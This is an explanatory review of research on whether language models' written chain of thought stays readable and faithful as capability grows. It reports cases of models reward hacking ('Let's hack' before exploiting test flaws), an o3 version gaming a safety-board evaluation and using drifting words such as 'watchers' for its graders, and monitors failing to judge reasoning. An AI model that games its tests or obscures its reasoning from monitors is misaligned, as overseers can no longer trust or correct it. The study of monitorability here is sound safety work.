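# Does rising capability make AI models' reasoning more or less legible to humans?

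## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be legible?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, work through problems partly in text, which people can read, and partly through arithmetic on long lists of numbers inside a neural network, which people cannot read without special tools. The text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer, is its chain of thought (CoT). In the narrow sense, legibility is how easily a reader can follow that text. More loosely, the word also covers whether the text is a true account of the work and whether a reader could catch the model doing something wrong. This matters in practice because developers already search chains of thought for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI laboratories, reports that models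 often write something like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests.

### How writing adds computation

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network passes the text so far through a stack of layers, often several dozen. One trip through the whole stack is called a forward pass. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The numbers the layers compute along the way are called activations. They last only as long as the task, unlike the weights, which training has already fixed. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) compares weights to the beliefs a person keeps while asleep and activations to the judgments a person is making right now.

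Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information moves only upwards through the layers during a pass. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for the current token and for earlier ones. Information from the top gets back to the bottom only through the written token, which the model then reads as input. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. If each layer counts as one step, a network with L layers can perform at most L dependent steps before it answers, or about L × (n + 1) if it first writes n tokens. For 80 layers and 500 tokens, the limit rises from 80 steps to roughly 40,000. Each written token carries little information, though, since a choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens conveys less than 17 bits.

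Extra tokens can improve a model's answers even when they are meaningless. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which researchers replaced the reasoning with filler such as rows of dots, and attributes the benefit to the additional forward pass that comes with each token. Identical dots cannot carry a result from the network's last layers back to its first, so they help more with parallel computation than with long sequences of steps. Still, a better score after a model writes out its reasoning does not prove that the content of the reasoning caused the improvement. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a review of earlier experiments on prompted models, found that written reasoning helped mainly with carrying out calculations and manipulating symbols, and had little benefit on commonsense questions.

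The number of steps in a pass is also a design choice. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Such a network can do more computation before it needs to write anything.

### How models learn to reason in text

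Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm runs the network over an enormous collection of mostly human writing and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Researchers track progress with perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pretraining also leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do, which Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior".

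In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. In outcome-based training, the score depends only on the result, such as whether the code passed its tests, so the text before it can take whatever form helps. Developers can also reward the steps themselves, which is called process supervision.

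A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. An early example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. Older models could write out steps when asked, but those steps were under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Korbak and colleagues argue that outcome-based training of reasoning models rewards the chain of thought only for leading to good answers, much as it does the model's activations. The chain may therefore contain things that training has removed from the final answers, such as a plan to cheat.

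### One word problem, four cases

A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 39 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 5. How many bags does she fill? The answer is 9.

Suppose a model writes "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 39 = 45. 45 ÷ 5 = 9." Anyone can follow this, so the text is legible. To test for reliance, meaning whether the model's answer depends on the text, an experimenter changes the first 84 to 94, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. If the model then gets 55 and answers 11, it relied on the text.

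Now suppose another model writes the same three sums, the experimenter makes the same change, and the answer is still 9. This model can compute the answer from the original question in its activations, and the written 84 made no difference. The text may be what *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls post-hoc rationalisation, plausible reasoning that a model generates after it has already reached the answer. Someone who read only the text could not tell the two models apart. This situation is common. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran this kind of test on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They altered one step in correct solutions to grade-school word problems, and the model followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of its continuations.

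A model can also rely on text that people can't read. To work out (84 − 39) ÷ 5 = 9, it might write "trays kelp, less marrow, fives 9", where training has turned "kelp" into its token for 84 and "marrow" into its token for 45. Replacing "kelp" with the model's token for 94 changes the answer to 11, so the model is using the text even though it is almost illegible to a person. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by scoring each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a person would need to reach the answer. An encoded chain can get full marks for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step. The legibility scale is deliberately narrow. Fluent text in a language other than the user's scores 0, while confused reasoning that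 has nothing to do with the answer can score 4 if it is easy to follow.

A model may also write only its answer, such as "9", without writing out any reasoning. Its no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability is how hard a problem it can solve this way. Because there is no reasoning text to grade, anyone who wants to know how the model got 9 has to examine its activations, where networks appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

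Models often use only part of their written chain of thought to reach an answer. *Opening the Black Box* reports that models frequently run several pathways in parallel while they write, some of them shortcuts, so a model may work out one part of a solution in the text and reach another part without relying on what it wrote.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning reports what produced the answer. Suppose the baker's problem comes with a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 11, and the model writes easy-to-follow sums that end in 11 without mentioning the professor. If the remark changed the answer, the text is legible but unfaithful. Low reliance does not show whether the text is faithful, since the model that answered 9 regardless may well have multiplied, subtracted and divided internally, just as it wrote. Emmons and colleagues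 point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because that would require checking the text against the internal computation, which nobody can yet fully interpret.

Monitorability is how well a reader, human or AI, can detect chosen properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, its actions or both. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise includes actions, outputs and other available evidence. A model with an unreadable chain of thought could therefore still be monitorable for some purposes, if its actions make its misbehaviour obvious. Monitorability also depends on who is reading.

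*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's stated reasoning appeared to affect its answers, but other models could not grade its analyses reliably. The researchers had DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, look for security holes in computer code. When they suppressed a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step mattered to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer. The jury gave the right grade 42% of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case the jury accepted an account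 of a memory overflow that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. The samples are small. The human graders agreed with each other only moderately, so the task is hard for people as well.

Li and colleagues also tested models on questions that came with a hint from an authority, such as a professor. A monitor identified the answers that the hint had changed, but so did a rule based only on the final answers, and seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism inside the network failed. The monitor's success therefore did not establish that the reasoning was faithful. They also warn that the summaries companies often publish in place of the raw chain of thought can leave out hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

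### What "more capable" can mean

Developers can improve a model by making it larger or pretraining it better, by giving it more reinforcement learning, or by letting it write for longer before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats these as three separate kinds of scaling, and later findings support the distinction. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links lower perplexity to better reasoning without text, and reinforcement learning to higher CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or wording of its chain of thought. The link between reinforcement learning and controllability may depend on the kind of training, since OpenAI had found in March 2026 that controllability rose with model size but fell with more post-training and longer thinking.

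*Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI study, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute. Two equally capable models may therefore differ in how much their reasoning reveals.

A new model generation usually changes several of these things at once, often along with the architecture and training data. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card (the safety document OpenAI published with Astra), which reports lower chain-of-thought monitorability than in earlier models. This drop matters to anyone who uses the model, but the comparison alone cannot show which change caused it.

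The choice of test matters as much. A small model may need to write down 84 to get to 9, while a larger one does not. If both are tested on the baker's rolls, reliance on the written text falls as models grow. But the larger model may rely on its text just as heavily when a problem is as hard for it as the baker's was for the small one. Jia and Mu found a similar pattern within a single model, Gemma, which followed altered numbers to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems and in 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic. Their experiment varied the task but not the size of the model, so it supports this reasoning but doesn't show what happens as models scale.

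The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone worried about a particular harmful act, such as misleading a user, should hold the task fixed, because the act gets no harder as models improve. Someone who wants to know whether the most advanced work of future models will be readable should compare tasks that are equally hard for each model. Emmons and colleagues grade reasoning only on difficult problems that the model answered correctly, because the model probably needed the reasoning there. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning.

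### Two expectations

There are decent reasons to expect legibility to improve with capability. Hard problems take more serial steps than a forward pass allows, so models do more of their reasoning in text as people give them harder problems. Better models also write better prose. Chalmers describes chains of thought as in a sense "pre-interpreted" because they are sentences that people already understand, though he adds that they are often unfaithful and incomplete. Some researchers hope that the gap between a model's computation and its explanation will narrow as models reason better. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses this hope but also cites recent work suggesting that in more advanced models the mismatch may only become harder to detect.

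Korbak and colleagues published the best-known statement of the opposite expectation in July 2025. The researchers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. Korbak and colleagues accept the argument from hard problems. Their "externalized reasoning property" has two parts: for sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The architecture ensures the first part, but the second depends on a habit from pretraining that outcome-based training does not reward models for keeping.

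The paper lists several ways in which models' reasoning could become less readable. Much more reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from ordinary English, as happened in some earlier experiments with smaller systems. Developers might reward chains of thought for being short or inoffensive, and so make them less faithful. Training pressure on the final answers can also affect the chains of thought, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might keep long reasoning entirely in the activations. Even with today's architecture, the paper notes, fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to do more complex reasoning internally. On tasks that don't require it, a monitor depends on the model's tendency to think out loud anyway, which is less reliable than a need to do so. Most of these concerns were inferred from how models work and are trained,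 with few measurements of frontier models to support them, and the paper asked developers to start measuring readability and publish the results.

The two expectations share most of their premises but differ on whether tasks will get harder faster than models get better at solving them without text, and on how long models will keep reasoning in ordinary language under heavy training. In May 2026, Taylor (2026) judged human-readable reasoning to be a contingent property under significant pressure in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. By September, safety researchers were saying that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on AISI's own tests of unreleased models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.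 They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models can become less monitorable because they write less, because their text leaves out what matters, or because their prose becomes harder to follow.

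## Is written reasoning becoming harder to read?

Most of the reasoning that outsiders can inspect is still ordinary English, though often long and repetitive. In March 2026, OpenAI judged that models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The clearest exceptions come from OpenAI's models, especially o3, a 2025 reasoning model that used some English words with meanings of its own. Researchers disagree about whether heavy reinforcement learning generally causes this or whether it resulted from something particular to OpenAI's training. The best-known evidence that larger models write less readable reasoning is now weaker, because a faulty server probably produced much of the nonsense in it.

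### Why wording can drift

Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not directly reward clear writing. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets five right, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. A common algorithm subtracts the group's average score, here 0.625, from each attempt's score and uses the difference to adjust the probability of every token in that attempt. The difference is +0.375 for every token in a correct attempt and −0.625 for every token in a wrong one.

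This calculation doesn't distinguish the tokens that helped from the ones that didn't. Suppose a model working on the baker's problem writes "kelp" for 84 in two of its attempts, and both happen to be correct. Training then makes "kelp" more likely, along with the sums around it. If the word helps, attempts that contain it will keep succeeding and its probability will keep rising, whether or not anyone can understand it. If it makes no difference, the increases and decreases in its probability should roughly cancel out over many problems, but training uses a limited number of attempts and can leave accidental habits behind. Hard problems probably make this worse, because models tend to ramble or repeat themselves in very long chains of thought, and when one of those chains ends in the right answer, the algorithm reinforces the rambling too. Agents rewarded only for completing a task together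 can drift in a similar way.

Several things help keep a model's reasoning close to ordinary human wording during reinforcement learning. After pretraining on human text, a string that no person would write has a tiny probability, so the model rarely produces one that training could reward. Developers often fine-tune a model on readable worked solutions before reinforcement learning starts. Many also subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. For each token, the penalty is β × log(p_new / p_start), where p_start is the token's probability under the starting model, p_new is its probability now, and β sets the strength. Suppose β is 0.001 and training has raised the probability of "kelp" from one in a million to one in ten. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so each use lowers the reward by about 0.01 points. A correct answer adds a whole point,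 so a penalty this weak would do little to stop a model from using strange words that help it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, and the model mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to follow. For R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek improved readability by adding readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Developers also often train a new model on its predecessor's chains of thought, which can pass on a clear style or a strange one. A model's writing style therefore depends partly on the earlier models it learned from, and differences between two companies' models may reflect their training data more than their capability.

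### Gibberish from a faulty server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 reasoning models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in their final responses. Anthropic's Claude models were much more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be harder to read, and reasoning was also less legible on harder questions. These results would have been the most direct evidence so far that readability falls as models grow, had they held up.

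Jose also cut off chains of thought when they passed a threshold of illegibility and found that accuracy fell by 53%. The paper's abstract does not specify whether this means 53 percentage points or 53% of the original accuracy. If a model had been right 60% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 7% in the first case and about 28% in the second. Either would be a large loss, but it wouldn't prove that the illegible text was useful, because cutting a chain short can also remove readable reasoning that comes later and leaves the model with fewer tokens in which to compute.

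The forum author nostalgebraist found the main problem by repeating part of the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026). R1's weights are public, so many companies host copies of it. Jose had used Targon's copy, and nostalgebraist ran the same code with Novita's. The set-up was otherwise the same. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

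The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No chain from Novita scored above 5, while Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7. One of the original chains contained the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", and the new run produced nothing similar. Novita's copy also did better on science questions, getting 41% fully right and 29% wrong, compared with 37% and 40% for Targon's. The gap was widest on questions where Targon's chains averaged 7 or more for illegibility. On those, Targon's copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Both companies appear to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference. A mistake in Targon's set-up is more likely.

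Jose replied to nostalgebraist that he found the new results convincing. He accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the paper's data, leaving some of its claims without good support. He also reported feedback that the AI grader had sometimes given poor scores to reasoning that was merely hard to follow. But he maintained that illegible reasoning might still help a model more than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would help it more. He thought the results for Alibaba's models were less likely to depend on the host, though he wasn't sure.

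With the correction, R1 no longer supports the claim that larger models write less legibly. In the original tests, R1 scored 4.3 and looked less legible than the smaller models DeepSeek had trained on its output, which scored about 3.3. At 2.3, R1 would look more legible than they do. But nobody has shown that the smaller models' scores are free of the same problem, so the new figures don't establish that larger models write more legibly.

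*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and detecting it with AI judges. Different judges gave inconsistent scores, and some may have marked text down for containing Chinese words that made sense in context. The researcher also gave QwQ complete chains of thought and had it answer from them. QwQ answered correctly more often from the less legible chains, but this relationship disappeared once the researcher controlled for length. Longer chains may have helped the model, and they also tend to be less legible.

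Claude's good scores are hard to interpret for another reason. Anthropic has acknowledged that it directly trained its earlier models' chains of thought. It stopped with Claude 4.5, but it began by fine-tuning the newer models on reasoning from the older ones, and in some training runs it accidentally gave the chains to the programs that grade answers. Claude's reasoning may be readable because of this training, so it doesn't show what a model would write if developers rewarded only its answers.

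### Near-perfect scores on hard problems

Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reached a much more favourable result in October 2025 with the 0-to-4 scales for legibility and coverage. They first tested their grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a good solution to a chemistry problem that they made gradually worse. In some versions they replaced explanations with flowery language, then nonsense, then random characters. In others they removed more and more of the derivation. The grader's scores fell as they expected, although they had adjusted its instructions using these same examples.

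In a larger check, Emmons and colleagues altered real chains of thought that had led to correct answers. To damage legibility, they put the text into simple codes, translated it into an invented language, switched languages every few words, or replaced words with random ones while keeping the grammar. Legibility scores dropped from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. When they deleted paragraphs or an important step instead, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high. The grader could evidently distinguish unreadable text from incomplete text.

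They then graded correct answers from five models on difficult tests of science, mathematics and visual puzzles. As percentages of the maximum, the average scores were:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No chain scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The grader mostly flagged repetitive or convoluted reasoning, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. Problems with coverage were a little more common. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes gave a solution that its reasoning had never mentioned, and Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess a crucial step without marking it as a guess. When the researchers used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, the scores were similar, though Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%.

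R1's 99.2% is hard to reconcile with Jose's original finding. The faulty server is probably the main reason, but the selection of answers may also have contributed. Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers, while the worst of Jose's R1 chains mostly led to wrong ones. The same breakdown in reasoning may produce both gibberish and a wrong answer, and Emmons and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases.

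The scores also can't establish a trend. They are so close to the maximum that they leave little room for differences between models, and a capable grader may follow steps that would confuse a person. Emmons and colleagues intended the scores mainly as a baseline to help developers notice if a later model did worse. They could test only models whose raw reasoning they could access, which excluded o3. The scores do show that a model can solve very hard problems while writing readable prose. Difficulty may still have some effect, since *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability, a broader property than readability, was consistently lower on harder tasks.

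### The strange vocabulary of o3

A much-quoted fragment of o3's reasoning reads "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The words are English, but the phrase has no obvious meaning. o3 also often used the words "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade". In some tests, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in ordinary web text. o3 used such unusual words more often when answering science questions than in tests of deception, so it is unlikely that it used them mainly to hide bad behaviour.

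The repetition and the strange word choices seem to have different causes. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) includes excerpts from a version of o3 taken after reinforcement learning for capability but before any safety training. That version uses words strangely but does not get stuck repeating them. In one test, it had to submit a copy of its private survey answers to a safety board, and it wrote, "So we need to replicate whichever orientation will produce 'CORRECT'." A patient reader can work out that "orientation" means something like "choice of answer". The repetition of "disclaim" appears to come mostly from the later safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on example chains of thought. Here, training the reasoning text directly seems to have made it harder to read.

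Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that some words changed meaning during training. Early on, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be supervising or grading it outside the task's scenario. These words were harder to spot than nonsense such as "illusions" because they look normal. The researchers found them only by reading a lot of text themselves; searching for "grader" or "reward" would not have found them. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for various things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment.

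By the end of this training, the model's reasoning about how it would be graded was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether it thought it was being tested. In several cases they couldn't tell from the chain of thought why it had misbehaved. These findings are the best public evidence that reinforcement learning can make a capable model's language drift. They come from successive versions of a single model, which rules out many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies' models.

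OpenAI has published few transcripts from newer models, and they show no consistent trend. Excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both from 2025, resemble o3's and contain some of the same odd words. Two chains of thought from GPT-5.2, published in 2026, don't contain those words but have a similar style. The safety evaluator Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from GPT-5.3-Codex, an early-2026 coding model, were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. The foreign words usually fit the meaning of the sentence and became more frequent when the model fell into repetitive loops. A bilingual reader could probably follow most of this reasoning, while someone who reads only English would miss an occasional word.

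### Is o3 the rule or the exception?

Critics of the idea that models drift away from English as they become more capable point out that no other company's models write like o3. Researchers who have read many chains of thought from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi describe them as much closer to ordinary prose. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably went through more reinforcement learning. If capability caused the drift, the stronger models should have drifted at least as far. On this view, o3's style was an accident of its training, and its successors write the same way because OpenAI trained them on o3's reasoning or something derived from it. The strange words in GPT-5 would then not count as separate evidence from those in o3.

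Others reply that some models may be readable because their developers rewarded clear reasoning, filtered out strange examples or fine-tuned them on tidy ones. Outsiders seldom know whether this happened. DeepSeek did little of this with R1-Zero, which mixed languages, and thought the problem serious enough to change its method. These researchers expect the meanings of words to change gradually, as in o3's use of "watchers", unless developers prevent it. They don't expect models to invent a language from nothing. They compare the result to a person's hurried private notes, which use familiar words but mean little to anyone else.

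The critics reasonably object that no model could ever count against the theory if an unreadable model is evidence for drift and a readable one is only evidence of hidden countermeasures. It's also far from certain that countermeasures work as intended, given what safety training seems to have done to o3. But the critics' evidence is mostly informal, from individual researchers reading chains of thought from models they had access to. Neither side has compared two otherwise identical models, one trained with pressure to write clearly and one without.

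Capability alone does not seem to determine how readable a model's reasoning is, at least for models up to early 2026. Emmons and colleagues' results and the experience of people who read other companies' models both fit this view better than they fit a steady decline in readability. But o3's reasoning did change during training, and there's no reason to think that only OpenAI could produce such changes. Developers who reward only answers and don't check the language of the reasoning risk similar changes, and nobody has measured the size of that risk well.

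### Pressure to be brief

Developers also have a more ordinary reason to change how models write, which is to cut costs. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* notes that reinforcement learning tends to make chains of thought longer and therefore more expensive. Many developers therefore add a penalty for length. Suppose the reward is accuracy minus 0.0002 per token. A model that writes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 on average. If it writes 200 tokens and is right 85% of the time, it scores 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81, so training favours the shorter text even though it is less accurate. Using 800 fewer tokens reduces the penalty by 0.16, so the shorter text would score higher at any accuracy above 74%.

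Developers can avoid most of this trade-off by applying the length penalty only to correct answers. One formula is R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z is how many standard deviations longer an answer is than the average correct attempt at the same problem, and σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1. With α set to 0.4, a correct answer of average length scores 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter scores 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer scores 0.71. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, so the model can't gain by stopping early with a wrong answer.

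Some of the lost text did not improve accuracy. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) describes a length penalty that starts only after accuracy is improving steadily and applies only to correct answers well above the minimum length. The penalty shortened responses by 40% in a logic task while performance rose by 14 points, and by 33% in mathematics with no loss of performance. The paper on optimal length likewise found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length in mathematics and programming. However, these results concern accuracy, and text that is sufficient for the model can still leave out what a human reader needs.

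Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the formula above and found that its reasoning became shorter and less thorough but revealed more about what had produced its answers. They gave the model a long passage containing one spelling mistake and had it count the errors. Before training, it recited every word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of the wrong cases it had skimmed paragraph by paragraph and reported no mistakes. But when a hint in the question changed the model's answer, the trained version was more likely to write that it had relied on the hint, even when the researchers compared chains of the same length.

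Stronger pressure to be brief can make the wording harder to understand. In another experiment, a model had to keep track of a series of coin flips under a length penalty that was hard to satisfy while writing the steps out clearly. The model used abbreviations, and a reader could no longer be sure what it was reasoning about. Penalties that left enough room to write the necessary steps clearly did not have this effect. The harm may therefore depend less on whether a developer penalises length than on whether the penalty leaves the model enough room to explain its reasoning.

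DeepSeek trained V3.2 with both a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. In long logic puzzles, the model's sentences start out fairly complete, then lose their verbs and the spaces after commas, and animal names shrink to abbreviations such as "Dg" for "Dog". This shorthand isn't efficient, because "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes only one. One shorthand passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out in full.

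A better explanation is that the model was imitating the way people write hurried notes. Even its occasional Chinese contains human typing errors. In one chain, it wrote 到 where the sentence needed 道. Both are pronounced dào, so a person typing by sound could easily confuse them, but the model doesn't type. Imitation is good for readability, since people can usually learn to read each other's shorthand. It's less reassuring about the future, because longer or harsher training might eventually produce abbreviations that really do save tokens.

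### What weaker readers lose

A chain of thought can also be easy to read sentence by sentence and still be hard to learn from. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), using small language models as the readers. They collected reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They then gave two much smaller models increasing portions of each chain, from the first few per cent to the whole text, and recorded how often the small models finished the problem correctly. A chain did well if it helped the small models throughout, not only by revealing the answer at the end.

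GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, answering 81% of questions correctly, but it came tenth in the main ranking of how much its reasoning helped. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which was right only 58% of the time, came second. But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were both among the most accurate, came first and third. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.35, which could easily arise by chance with only 12 models. Helpfulness correlated much more strongly with the length of the reasoning, at +0.68. The ranking changed only moderately when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so the longer chains weren't helping just because they contained more words.

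The ranking includes two sizes of model from each of three families, and in each family the larger model was less helpful to small models reading its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B ranked tenth and the 20B version tied for eighth; Gemma-3-27B tied for eighth and the 12B version ranked seventh; Qwen3-8B ranked sixth and the 4B version fifth. These differences are tiny, and the pattern doesn't hold for R1, which did far better than a smaller model trained on its reasoning. At most, the differences suggest that larger models skip steps that smaller ones need.

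Skipping steps can make errors harder to catch. Roytburg and colleagues had a small model, Phi-3-Mini, judge whether mathematical reasoning was right or wrong. On mistakes the models had made naturally, its F1 score was 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.63 for the smaller GPT-OSS. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct. In mathematics generally, more helpful chains of reasoning were also easier to check. This advantage disappeared in graduate-level science after the researchers accounted for length, probably because a small model can't check facts it doesn't know, however clearly they are written.

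These readers were small models, and people might struggle with different things. The results still help explain why GPT-OSS-120B did so poorly here even though Emmons and colleagues gave it 99.7% for legibility. A strong grader can understand every sentence and fill in any missing steps between them, while a weaker reader gets lost. If this is also true of people, future models' reasoning could become harder to follow even if it is still written in good English.

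Developers may be able to shorten reasoning without losing as much information. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) presents a method in which the model condenses each block of its reasoning into a short summary. Two people checked 20 of these summaries and found that only one left out critical information. The test was very small, and even a complete summary can't restore steps the model never wrote down.

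## Do larger models depend on the reasoning they write?

Larger models tend to depend less on their written reasoning when a problem is easy for them. When a problem takes more steps than they can do internally, they depend on it almost completely, at least up to 14 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), which is small by today's standards. An influential 2023 experiment seemed to show reliance peaking in mid-sized models and falling in larger ones, but part of that pattern probably came from how the researchers measured it. Even when the written reasoning matters, AI judges struggle to identify which steps affected the answer.

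### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports several tests of how much a model's answers rely on its written reasoning, rather than of faithfulness. An Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to algebra word problems, and wrote about four sentences of reasoning for each question.

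To see how much of the text the model needed, the researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer immediately. They then plotted how often this answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. Suppose that on algebra problems the answers match 40% of the time with none of the text, 50% with a quarter of it, 60% with half, 80% with three quarters and 100% with all of it. If straight lines join these points, the curve's average height is (0.45 + 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.90) ÷ 4 = 0.65, so the area over it is 0.35. On science questions the rates might be 90, 92, 94, 97 and 100%, which leaves an area of about 0.06. If the text never made any difference, the area would be 0.

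The real scores ranged from 0.44 for algebra to 0.02 for the easiest science questions. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% on the three sets with the lowest scores.

In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the original model's reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order as before, with scores from 0.52 for algebra down to 0.07.

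A model could also rely on some feature of its text other than the meaning, such as a code in the punctuation or choice of words. The paraphrase test checks for this. A separate model rewords the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, so it can't add hints, and the original model then continues the reasoning and answers. If "kelp" stood for 84 in the baker's problem, rewording would probably destroy the code and lead to more wrong answers. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the tasks, so the model seems to have used the ordinary meaning of its text. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from extra computation alone. But Anthropic had trained this model as a chat assistant, before extended reinforcement learning on hard problems became common, and these results may not hold for today's reasoning models.

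A model can evidently rely on written reasoning that barely improves its accuracy or even lowers it. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning changed the model's answers more than on any other set except algebra, but it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, writing out reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points.

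### A peak at 13 billion parameters

Lanham and colleagues then compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computing time, they skipped the full tests and measured how often each model's answer with written reasoning differed from its answer without it. On six of the eight question sets, the 13-billion-parameter model's answer changed most often. Smaller models gained little or nothing from reasoning, so they may not have been able to use it. Larger models could often answer correctly without it.

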